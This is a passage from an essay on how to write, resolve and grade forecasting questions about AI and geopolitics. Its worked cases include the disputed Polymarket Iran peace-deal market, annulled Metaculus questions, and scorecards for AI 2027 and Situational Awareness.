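1. **Gather the source.** Save dated copies of every relevant text in the original language. For a "no", also record which websites were searched, with which words and on which day, because otherwise nobody can tell a missing document from an overlooked one.
2. **Apply the wording.** Two people who made no forecast on the question read the texts separately. Each writes down an answer and the sentence in the criteria that decides it, and only then do they compare notes.
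3. **Hear objections.** Publish a provisional answer and give forecasters a fixed time, such as a week, to point out a fact the resolvers missed or a sentence they misread. Objectors should disclose their own forecasts. Most will have something to gain, which doesn't make them wrong.
4. **Decide or annul.** Annul only when the question itself is at fault, for instance because its source has vanished without a fall-back or the organisers gave forecasters wrong facts. A surprising or embarrassing outcome is not a reason.
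5. **Publish the reasoning.** Include the reading that lost and why it lost, so that later questions with similar wording can follow the precedent.

Suppose that in October 2027 a White House fact sheet says both countries will keep a person in control of drone swarms, while the Chinese defence ministry's text says that humans must supervise them. One resolver answers "yes", and the other answers "no" because he considers supervision weaker than control. From their disagreement, the resolution council can see that it must decide whether supervision counts as control, and it can ask two translators how they would translate the Chinese verb. If the resolvers had discussed the texts first, the more confident one might have persuaded the other, and nobody would have noticed the ambiguity.

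### A "permanent" peace deal

One of the largest disputes in Polymarket's history concerned markets on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's rules, which required the agreement to indicate explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Explicitly temporary agreements, such as an extension of the two-week ceasefire announced in April, didn't count. The two governments could qualify by signing or formally adopting a written agreement, or by each clearly and publicly confirming that they had definitively reached an agreement.

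Washington and Tehran announced an agreement over the weekend of 13 and 14 June 2026. On Monday 15 June, the deadline for one of the markets, more than $345 million of trading on the question was in limbo, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Traders disagreed about every part of the test:

| Requirement | Case for "yes" | Case for "no" | Clause that would have settled it |
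|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting end to hostilities | The memorandum declares an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" | It also commits both sides to reach a final agreement within 60 days | "An agreement that provides for a later, final agreement does not count" |
| A written agreement by 15 June | Both sides had settled on a memorandum | Trump signed it on 17 June | "The date of the last signature decides" |
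| Or public confirmation by both governments | Trump posted that the deal "is now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed the memorandum | Losing traders argue that Washington made no official statement and that Iran backtracked | "A leader's post on social media does not count" |

The arguments for "yes" come mainly from The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), and those for "no" from Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. Each clause in the last column could equally have set the opposite rule, but traders needed a rule on each point before they bet.

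Polymarket leaves such disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Once someone proposes an answer, others have a few hours to challenge it. A challenge starts a vote that lasts two or three days, in which holders get one vote per token. Voters on the winning side receive some of the tokens that the losing side staked.

On Wednesday 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power backed "yes". That day Trump told reporters the deal was a memorandum and added, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." The vote ended in "yes", and Polymarket paid out. A group of losing traders has threatened to sue, and Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that Polymarket did not respond to its questions.

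Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, found that 565 people took part in the vote and that the seven largest holders, who all voted "yes", had 50.3% of the votes. He also linked at least three accounts that voted "yes" to accounts that had bet on "yes". He has an interest in the result, but an earlier Bloomberg analysis similarly found that nine accounts held more than half of the tokens used in disputes.

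The seven largest holders didn't need to overrule the other voters. If "no" had less than 1% of the votes, at least 98% of the votes outside the seven went to "yes". Nearly everyone may have read the rules the same way. But a voter who thought "no" was right and expected the big holders to choose "yes" would have lost tokens by voting honestly, so near-unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement here than it would be among people with nothing at stake.

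The answer was defensible on permanence, because the test under the rules was what the agreement indicated, and the memorandum used the word "permanent". It was weaker on the date because, without a signature by 15 June, "yes" depended on counting Trump's post and the Iranian statement as definitive confirmation.

The fighting did not stop. Ynetnews reported that the two sides had attacked each other the week before its article. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket on X* (2026) reported that in October, Polymarket's X account quoted Trump as saying the conflict would end "as soon as I want it to end". The voters may still have read the rules correctly, since the rules concerned the text of an agreement and not whether the peace held. But the continued fighting shows that the question was a poor substitute for the one most people cared about.

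Trading also continued during the dispute. 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese news report, put trading on the 15 June market at up to $66 million when the dispute began. The total passed $120 million within two days and finished at $177 million, so more than 60% of the trading took place after the challenge. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, points out that people could by then bet on how the arbitrators would rule. From then on, the price was a forecast about token holders rather than Iran. Anyone who cites a disputed market as evidence should use the last price before the challenge, and a market's rules should suspend trading when a challenge arrives.

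Chepkova contrasts Polymarket with its rival Kalshi, which settles markets under its own regulated rulebook. Kalshi therefore doesn't rely on anonymous voters, but an ambiguous memorandum still doesn't fit "yes" or "no" under its rules.

The question on military AI also depends on confirmation from both governments, but it requires an official text from each, so a remark like Bessent's on CNBC would not be enough by itself.

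### A sale in May that came out in June

Earlier in June, token holders had decided another contested market, on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the company's filing with the US securities regulator showed a sale of 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. But the filing appeared after the deadline, and token holders voted "no". Two traders who had bet on "yes" sued Polymarket on 3 July. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that they complained that the filing was the market's designated source.

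The two votes look inconsistent, but both fit the principle that the answer depends on what the public knew at the deadline. Voters rejected Strategy's sale, which happened in time, and accepted the Iran memorandum, which was signed too late. Traders could have relied on the principle if Polymarket had written it down.

Most questions about AI and power should instead leave time for the event to be reported, as the question about thefts by criminals using AI does by allowing for investigations. The clause should give two dates: "The event must happen by 31 December 2027, and the source must report it by 31 December 2028."

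### Voided for an error in the background

Sometimes the criteria are sound but the organisers have given forecasters wrong information. Foretell asked what share of software engineers' job postings would allow remote work in the first quarter of 2021, then voided the question because of an error in the historical data it had reported. The same indicator's huge departure from trend had outweighed the other indicators in Foretell's 2020 scores.

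The historical data supplied with a question is not part of its resolution criteria, but forecasters start from it. The AI survey with the outdated revenue figure shows how far a bad starting point can skew a forecast. Scores on such a question partly measure whether forecasters trusted the organisers' data.

Voiding a question discards the good forecasts with the bad ones, so a better clause would be: "If the organisers find an error in the background data, they will post a correction and score only forecasts made at least a week afterwards." If too little time remains for that, they should void the question. Foretell issued a new version for the third quarter of 2021. It named the countries covered and specified the source as the data available on 1 October, the day after the quarter ended.

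### Ordering from Starbucks

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest on Metaculus. The 2025 contest included Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about whether they could do so through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. It opened on 10 January and drew 1,298 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 75%. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January, 11 months before it was due to close.

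The phrase "be able to" in the title leaves unclear who must have the ability and how much the AI must do. A feature for a few thousand paying subscribers might or might not be enough. The AI might have to place the order and pay, fill a basket for the user to approve, or merely open a delivery company's website.

A clause describing a test would remove most of these doubts. It could read, "The question resolves 'yes' if two named testers, using accounts that any American adult can buy for at most $30 a month, each have a drink delivered after typing only their order, their address and a confirmation." Many questions about AI capabilities have the same difficulty, because perhaps nobody has tried what a model can supposedly do.

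Annulling the question early did less harm than annulling it late would have. Metaculus was not due to record the forecasts for one of its scores until 1 February, so nobody yet had a result to protect. By December, if the answer looked like "no", a forecaster who had said 90% would have had a strong incentive to call the question hopelessly ambiguous.

One question in every conditional pair is annulled by design, so annulment is not always a sign of failure. But unplanned annulments are unlikely to be a random sample of questions. Outcomes that are secret, disputed or politically awkward are harder to resolve than quiet ones, so a record that drops them will make the world look calmer than it was. The organisers should list annulled questions beside the scored ones, with the answer each would have had under each reading of the criteria.

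### The letter and the spirit

One of Foretell's questions was about how many skilled-worker visas the five biggest technology companies would receive in the American fiscal year 2022, but its criteria named the government's summary for fiscal 2021 as the source. Taken literally, the criteria would have resolved the question with the wrong year's data. The title also described the year as running from September 2021 through October 2022, which is 14 months, though the criteria correctly gave 1 October to 30 September.

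Almost anyone would overlook such a slip and use the 2022 summary, so hardly anybody thinks a resolver should follow a question's exact wording in every case. People disagree about how far a resolver may depart from the wording to follow what the author meant.

Accountants have a similar disagreement. American accounting relies more on detailed rules, and international accounting on general principles that accountants apply case by case. Detailed rules leave little to the judgement of whoever applies them, so they suit people who don't trust one another. They also make the result easier to predict. But people find loopholes, and the rules then have to be revised constantly.

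Forecasters tend to want to know exactly what they will be scored on, while their readers want to learn about the world. A question about the number of Covid-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a question about how fast countries produced tests. A forecaster who understood this would score well but tell a health minister little about the disease.

Precise wording can even make a question a worse measure of what its author cares about. Suppose someone asks whether the US Senate will pass a particular gun bill with at least 51 votes. If Congress passes the same restrictions inside a larger bill, the question resolves "no" even though the event the author cared about has happened. Asking about "a bill such as" this one would make borderline cases harder to decide, but in those cases it would at least be unclear whether Congress had restricted guns.

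Similarly, if a source shuts down, a rule that its last published figure stands is clear but can give an absurd answer. A rule that uses "the best published estimate" might need an arbiter, but the answer would still be an estimate of the right quantity.

A common compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and the author's intention when it is ambiguous. One objection is that people disagree about what is clear. In the Iran dispute, traders on both sides thought the rules plainly supported them. Another is that judging by intention works in a small group of like-minded people but not among thousands of strangers, who may lose more from not knowing how a question will be resolved than they gain from a more sensible answer.

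The author can partly solve this by stating the question's intention in the criteria, where everyone can read it before forecasting. For the question on military AI, the author could write, "This question is meant to find out whether both governments have publicly accepted a specific limit on their armed forces, whatever words they use for AI." A resolver who met an unexpected term could then rely on that sentence instead of guessing what the author meant.

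The right balance also depends on what people will use the answer for:

| Use | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scored tournament | Follow clear wording, use the stated intention when it is ambiguous, and annul if two readings remain reasonable | Only points are at stake, and one lost question among hundreds costs little |
| Market with real money | Follow the wording, and never add a clarification that changes the answer once trading has begun | Traders are strangers who paid for a contract as written, and one wrong answer can cost them their savings |
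| Policy advice | Report what happened in the sense the reader cares about, and mention the official answer | An official who read only "permanent peace deal: yes" would be badly misinformed |

The same questions can be used to score forecasts and to update beliefs. If Ana and Ben forecast whether a government would lift a restriction on an AI model, and it lifted the restriction on paper but imposed a similar one a week later, they should still record "yes" for the score, because the wording they agreed on was met. But they should change their minds about company power less than they had promised to after a "yes", because the promise assumed a real reversal.

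### When no public record can decide

No document will settle some of the most important questions about AI and power. The Chinese government is unlikely to publish what it spends on training AI models, and the line between state and private spending there is blurred anyway. In such cases, the organisers can name a resolution council, a group of people who give their best estimate or verdict.

A council can also answer questions about what would have happened, which removes trivial pathways like the one in the Dota 2 question. For example, it could decide whether the methods of 2020 could have trained a program to play Othello better than any human, using only self-play and a given budget, even if nobody had built one. Councils can also compare results on two different benchmarks, or rule on a loose term such as "built-in expert knowledge".

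A council needs rules of its own:

- The organisers name the members, and a replacement for each, before forecasting opens.
- Members make no forecasts on the question and hold no bets on it.
- Each member writes down a verdict before any discussion.
- The council publishes its verdicts and keeps a list of past ones.

Three judges are a reasonable minimum for a panel. If each has an 80% chance of judging correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But people with similar training make similar mistakes, so choosing a third judge with a different background may improve accuracy more than adding two similar ones. With a larger pool, the organisers can draw the judges for each question at random, so that nobody knows in advance whom to lobby and forecasters have less reason to study one judge's opinions.

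In the Iran vote, seven holders had enough tokens to decide the outcome by themselves, as a council would. But nobody had appointed them, their names were unknown, and they could bet on the question they were deciding.

A survey of experts spreads the decision among more people. It suits matters of professional opinion, such as whether American or Chinese laboratories lead in some field. The criteria must specify the list of people to ask, the exact wording, the minimum number of replies and the share that counts as "yes". Otherwise the answer may depend on who happens to reply. Experts in a survey also seldom discuss the evidence, so a council is better when the answer requires reading a long record.

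An author can also resolve a question to their own opinion. If nobody ran a decisive test, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would resolve to the author's own probability that an existing AI system could have beaten the community with four months of one engineer's work. The author promised not to bet. Resolving to a probability avoids forcing a doubtful case into "yes" or "no". If the author settled on 60%, a forecaster who had said 70% would have a squared gap of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. However, forecasters have to predict one person's judgement, including any quirks.

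Vague predictions that people have already published may have no resolution criteria. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) notes that scoring normally works only for forecasts clear enough to resolve, and proposes scoring vaguer ones by inferring the probabilities that their wording implies. Since readers interpret words like "fair chance" so differently, such scores are better for comparing large numbers of forecasts than for judging one pundit.

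### Forecasting what a panel will say

Organisers can also ask forecasters what a panel will conclude at some later date, then score them against the panel's answer. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Members then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress.

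In its first results, released in November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. Similarly, forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is very different from giving her a 55% chance of winning.

An example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because some members will be easily impressed. The share she should expect is:

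0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is the best answer under squared error, which the organisers used here. If they had scored the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. So the same belief can lead to a forecast of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% to the question about votes would believe that rapid progress had a (23 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 4% chance. If she instead expected 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, her answer would imply a 21% chance. Converting the published average into a probability therefore requires knowing how accurately the experts expected one another to vote.

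Some respondents probably answered the simpler question anyway. The scenarios and the question took up three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted having misread the question. A footnote in the institute's report gave a third version, describing the answers as the probability that the panel would choose each scenario.

Readers noticed the mistake within days. The institute corrected the report, which now describes the result as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". This fixed the description but couldn't show what each respondent had meant. The mistake concerned only one of 18 questions, and the institute argued that its main findings also rested on other evidence.

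The institute had good reasons to ask how the panel would vote. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives a result to score the forecast against. The vote also separates forecasting from advocacy, because a member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still score well by accurately predicting how the others will vote.

The repair is to ask for the personal belief as well and leave it unscored. For the claim that AI is shifting power from states to companies, a panel could answer:

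1. What is the probability that companies will have gained power over governments by the end of 2030, as the attached definition describes it?
2. What is the probability that most of this panel will say so when asked in January 2031?
3. If it does happen, what share of the panel will say so? And if it doesn't?

The answers to the second question can be scored, and so can the answers to the half of the third that applies after the panel's verdict. Comparing the first two answers shows how far a forecaster trusts the panel. A forecaster who gives 30% to the first and 60% to the second thinks the panel could well report a shift that hasn't happened.

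The organisers also have to make sure the panel still exists at the end of 2030. The institute's survey began in June 2025 and is due to last three years, so someone will have to bring its members back. Some will have left the field or stopped replying, and those who remain may be the most excited about AI. The question should say, "The organisers will ask everyone who answered in 2025, and will annul the question if fewer than half reply."

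## Judging the claim by the answers

A broad claim, such as that AI is driving an arms race, is easiest to judge from resolved questions when people do most of the work before they know the answers.

### Writing the verdicts in advance

Ana and Ben each wrote down what they would believe after a "yes" and after a "no" to a single question. With several questions, they need a number for every combination of answers.

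Suppose an analyst gives a 40% chance to the claim that the United States and China are in a military AI race. She chooses three events that could happen in 2027:

- The Pentagon's AI budget grows by at least a quarter.
- Washington adds export controls on AI chips.
- The Pentagon relaxes a testing rule for AI and gives China as the reason.

For simplicity, she gives each event a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the answers were independent, three "yes" answers would be 0.6³ ÷ 0.3³ = 8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the claim would then rise from 40% to 84%.

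But one administration makes all three decisions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the president's general attitude to China settles all of them, so that either all three events happen or none does. Otherwise each depends on separate causes. The chance of three "yes" answers is now:

- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.164

The ratio is only about 2.5, and her belief should rise to 62%. She can do the same sum for the other combinations:

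| Number of "yes" answers | Belief if she treats the answers as independent | Belief if she allows for the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 23% |
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 60% | 60% |
| Three | 84% | 62% |

Two "yes" answers support the claim almost as strongly as three. A mixed result shows that the president's attitude didn't determine all three answers, so each one counts as separate evidence. Treating the answers as independent overstates how much three "no" answers weaken the claim.

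Few people can put a number on a shared cause directly. It is easier to ask, "If the claim were false and I already knew that one of these events had happened, how likely would the next one be?" In this example the answer is 65%, up from 30% without that knowledge. If the claim were true, it would be 80%, so another "yes" is only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. When questions are this closely linked, counting the whole group once is a good shortcut. A single "yes" would bring her probability for the claim to 57%, not far from the correct 62%.

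The table also shows the analyst, before she spends anything on forecasters, that her probability for the claim will stay between 23% and 62% whatever the answers are. If she needs more certainty, she should add a question that depends on decisions in Beijing.

### Grading AI 2027

Most claims about AI never get a table like this. Someone publishes an essay, and a grader later chooses the criteria, already knowing how events turned out. Even an honest grader then has a lot of latitude in judging the claims.

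*AI 2027* is a favourable case, because its writers tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In February 2026 they compared 15 of their numerical predictions with events, asking how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of what they had predicted, but the figure depends on how they averaged:

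| Method | Pace relative to the scenario |
|---|---|
| Average within categories first, then across them | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The project preferred the category figures because it considers computing power less central than what the models can do. Predictions about computing power are also likely to be right or wrong together, which is another reason not to count them as seven separate results. Self-interest doesn't explain the choice, since this method gave the project its lowest score.

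The forecast for METR's time horizon could count as a success or a failure. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The grade should be based on the published version, with the result for the corrected version given beside it, because the published version is what readers saw.

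*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had graded the scenario more favorably, finding the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and progress about one month behind. A reader replied that the scenario had come out only about four months before its August predictions fell due, so a delay of about a month meant that progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. Both descriptions are accurate, but giving the delay in months makes the forecast sound more successful than giving it as a percentage.

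In August 2026, AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70% to 90%. By then it had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included one of the worst misses, a predicted score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified when the best model had reached 74.5%. Dropping a low result raises the average even if nothing in the world has changed, so a regrade should also give the figure for the old list.

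In November the verdict changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and concluded that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress had probably sped up, but the indicator had changed too. The February grade averaged benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures, while the November grade was based on how much AI speeds up AI research.

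The predictions about China were less accurate. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power by mid-2026, and the project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. The 70% to 90% figure mostly describes technology and revenue, so it is a poor guide to how well the scenario predicted global power.

The project did call one prediction about China, that Chinese models would be about six months behind, "basically right". The August post puts the measured gap at about seven months and another copy of it, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it at four, but both call the prediction basically right. If the writers had stated a margin of one month beforehand, the prediction would have passed at seven months and failed at four.

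The August post also contains a small example of correlated evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was struck that three ways of forecasting when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date "independently". The forecasts start from time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and revenue, but all three feed into one model, and Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for each. According to a footnote, the forecasters might also have been subconsciously confirming what they already thought, although they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a single estimate, but weaker than agreement between three independent ones.

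### Two scorecards for one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and that the United States and China would be in an arms race. Two people have since graded it on the same forum. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Harris had Claude check the main claims in March and Google's Gemini look for mistakes. The user Edison published another set of grades, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, in June 2026.

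| Prediction | Harris | Edison |
|---|---|---|
| US–China competition | Intensified as predicted, with most details right | No separate grade |
| Open models will fade | Missed that they would thrive at the frontier | Wrong, and the clearest miss |
| A US government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 | Government is behind, but the deadline hasn't passed | Open |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $60 billion at best | Behind, but not on the list of graded predictions |

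The graders agree about open models, but their judgments are hardly independent. Claude gathered the evidence for both, and Edison also used Harris's evaluation as a source.

They differ mainly over how well the essay's geopolitical argument has held up. Harris's list of correct details includes Chinese advances in chips, espionage and the Communist Party "waking up" to AI. Edison argues that the mistake about open models damages the case for a race. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to lock down American models to keep the capability from rivals, but if a nearly equal model is free to download a few months later, secrecy only delays them.

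You can't tell from either scorecard whether there is an arms race. When a commenter told Harris he saw no evidence of one, Harris posted Claude's reply that it "depends on your definition". Definitions also explain why Harris counted the party's awakening as correct in March, while the AI Futures Project wrote in August that "China Wakes Up" had not happened. The project was looking for a specific change in how China organises its AI companies.

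Whether open models have faded also depends on the measure. Edison put the leading Chinese models, used as a proxy for open ones, three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper, so by that measure open models have not faded. But Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. By this measure open models have lost ground since the essay appeared, although the gap is still small.

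Unlike most graders, Edison wrote down what would reverse the verdicts. For example, "wrong" goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Writing this down is a good habit, but the threshold favors keeping the verdict of "wrong". If the gap grew from six months to 17, open models would have faded a great deal and the grade would still be "wrong".

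Edison also points out that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard covers numerical predictions more than strategic claims. The missing grade for US–China competition is an example.

### What half credit hides

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The score is 20% if only hits count and 45% if partials get half credit.

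For all 69 predictions since 2018, the two methods give 48% and 57%. The gap is wider for 2025 because five of that year's ten grades were partial, compared with eight of the previous 59.

A partial is supposed to mean that the prediction had the right direction but failed a specific condition. The one-line reasons in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) show that the label covers several situations:

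| Prediction | What happened | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack using AI or deepfakes sets off the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | The Security Council took up AI risks, but no attack prompted it | Miss |
| Opposition to data centres sways some American elections in 2026 | Critics won primaries, but the November vote came after publication | Leave open |
| Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | He issued an order against such laws, but there was no ruling | Two questions |
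| A film made with AI wins major praise and causes a backlash | A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then refused to show it | Two questions, with a threshold for "major praise" |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery | Several teams reported one, but people disagreed about their importance | A panel decides |

Leaving out the data-centre prediction, which nobody could yet grade, gives 22% or 44%.

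Asking for a probability on each of two questions makes half credit unnecessary. Someone who gave the executive order a 60% chance and the Supreme Court ruling a 10% chance would have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.01, which give them credit for expecting the order and doubting the ruling.

Probabilities would also show whether 20% is a bad result. The report says that most of its predictions are unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. Two hits out of ten is the expected result if the report gave each prediction a 20% chance, but a very bad one if it gave each 70%. Small samples are also a problem. The report scored 38% on geopolitics in a July 2026 analysis, but that covered only four predictions, and one more hit in place of a miss would have raised the score to 63%.

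### Too early, right in spirit, wrong indicator

When the answers go against a claim, its author has three common replies. Each is sometimes fair.

A forecast can miss because it is too early. The *State of AI Report* predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report still rightly scores the prediction as a miss.

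Whether an author should keep the broader belief after a missed deadline depends on the dates they gave beforehand. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance, half of it before the end of 2027, should lower that to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7) if 2027 passes without it. If they had put the whole 60% before the end of 2027, they should lower it to zero. Kokotajlo can fairly say he allowed for a later date if AI doesn't transform AI research in 2027, because Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed at the launch that his median had already moved to 2028. A delay that the author announces only after the deadline should count as a new prediction, recorded with its new date and the earlier miss.

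*Right in spirit.* In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2025 there would be AI agents that could browse the internet and work alone for long periods. He expected developers to build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents arrived, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research, as he tells Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The prediction should count as right for anyone who cared about the agents, but as wrong for anyone deciding whether to invest in game-playing AI.

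A grader who forgives near misses in this way should also mark down lucky hits. The *State of AI Report* predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, and counted a hit when Kimi K3 led a web development ranking in July, though it says this wasn't overall supremacy. Judging the prediction by its spirit turns the hit into a partial and lowers the year's score to 10% or 40%.

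The defence fails for another prediction Kokotajlo discussed in the same interview. He had predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split Americans into separate online worlds by 2026. He said he had basically missed this, but thought the propaganda's effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but nobody has measured such an effect, so it should be recorded as "unknown" and the forecast should get no credit for it.

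*Wrong indicator.* The AI Futures Project's largest miss was about public attention to AI, which it had tied to a particular opinion survey. The survey showed no progress, but AI seemed to the writers much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A commenter replied that the writers mostly notice people who care about AI, and that he trusted the survey more than their impression. One of the writers agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey too, but suggested other measures, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic AI risks.

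Another suggestion was to drop the category because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good argument, but dropping the category would also have made the scenario look more accurate, and nobody seems to have acted on the argument before the disappointing survey result. The objection is fair if the person raising it would have done so whatever the result. The best evidence of that is a dated note from before the result, or a fault in the survey unrelated to the result, such as a change in the wording. Without such evidence, the miss should still count, and the new measure should start with the next round.

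### When an indicator goes stale

Some indicators stop tracking the concept they were chosen to measure while a question is still open. Stanford HAI reports that tests designed to stay hard for years are saturating within months. Publishers also change their methods. METR issued a new version of its time-horizon measure in January 2026, and Kokotajlo's team switched to it.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the switch among the reasons its forecasts moved earlier. The same list includes a change to the time horizon that Kokotajlo thought AI would need to automate coding, which he lowered from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes are reasonable in a personal forecast, and the update discloses both. The switch only replaces the measure of progress, but Kokotajlo lowered the threshold after seeing what a new model could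 do, and a test of a claim should count that as a change of belief.

The organisers should write down before the start when they will replace an indicator. Three triggers cover most cases:

- The best score passes a set level, such as 90%.
- The publisher's new method changes past figures by more than the distance between two of the question's thresholds.
- Someone who believes the claim and someone who doubts it both say that neither answer would now change their mind.

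A disappointing reading is not a trigger.

The old question should stay open and resolve as written. The organisers should open a second question with the new indicator and report both for a time. If the old answer now deserves less weight in the verdict, someone who hasn't seen it should set the new weight.

An entry in the record of changes might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Retired indicator | Best Chinese score on a mathematics test |
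| Last reading | 97% on 30 June 2027 |
| Reason | American and Chinese models both score above 95% |
| Effect of the old indicator on the claim | Made China look level with the United States |
| Replacement | Average lag in days |
| Overlap | Both reported from July to December 2027 |
| Approved by | One believer and one doubter |
| Belief that China has caught up | 55% with the old indicator, 35% with the new one |

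The effect on the claim matters most when readers compare several entries. If every retired indicator had been going against the organisers' view, readers should suspect the choices even if each reason looks sound. When switching indicators changes the verdict by itself as much as it does here, the organisers should publish both numbers.

### A short report to a decision-maker

A minister or general will not read the criteria. They need the answers, what the analyst infers from them and what nobody measured, preferably on one page. With invented results for the three Pentagon and export questions, the analyst's report might read:

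> **Are the United States and China in a military AI race?** (February 2028)
>
> They probably are. We put the chance at 62%, up from 40% a year ago. In 2027 the Pentagon's AI budget grew by 31%. Washington added export controls on AI chips in May, and in September the Pentagon waived a testing rule for drones, citing Chinese progress. We had expected all three to be more likely in a race. But one administration made all three decisions, and its general attitude to China could explain them, so we counted them as little more than one piece of evidence. We fixed this method in January 2027, before we knew the answers. We did not measure China's military spending on AI, because Beijing publishes no figure. We also could not see classified waivers in either country, or tell whether the Pentagon would have spent the money without a Chinese rival. One member of our team, who doubted the claim from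 the start, puts the chance at 50% because she thinks the budget increase owes more to Congress than to China. Reliable evidence that China's army is responding to American programmes would change our estimate more than another decision in Washington.

The analyst could have written "all three indicators point to an AI arms race". That would be accurate, but it would leave most readers far more certain than 62%. Every answer in the report is about Washington, so the paragraph on what nobody measured should stay even if an assistant cuts the page by half.
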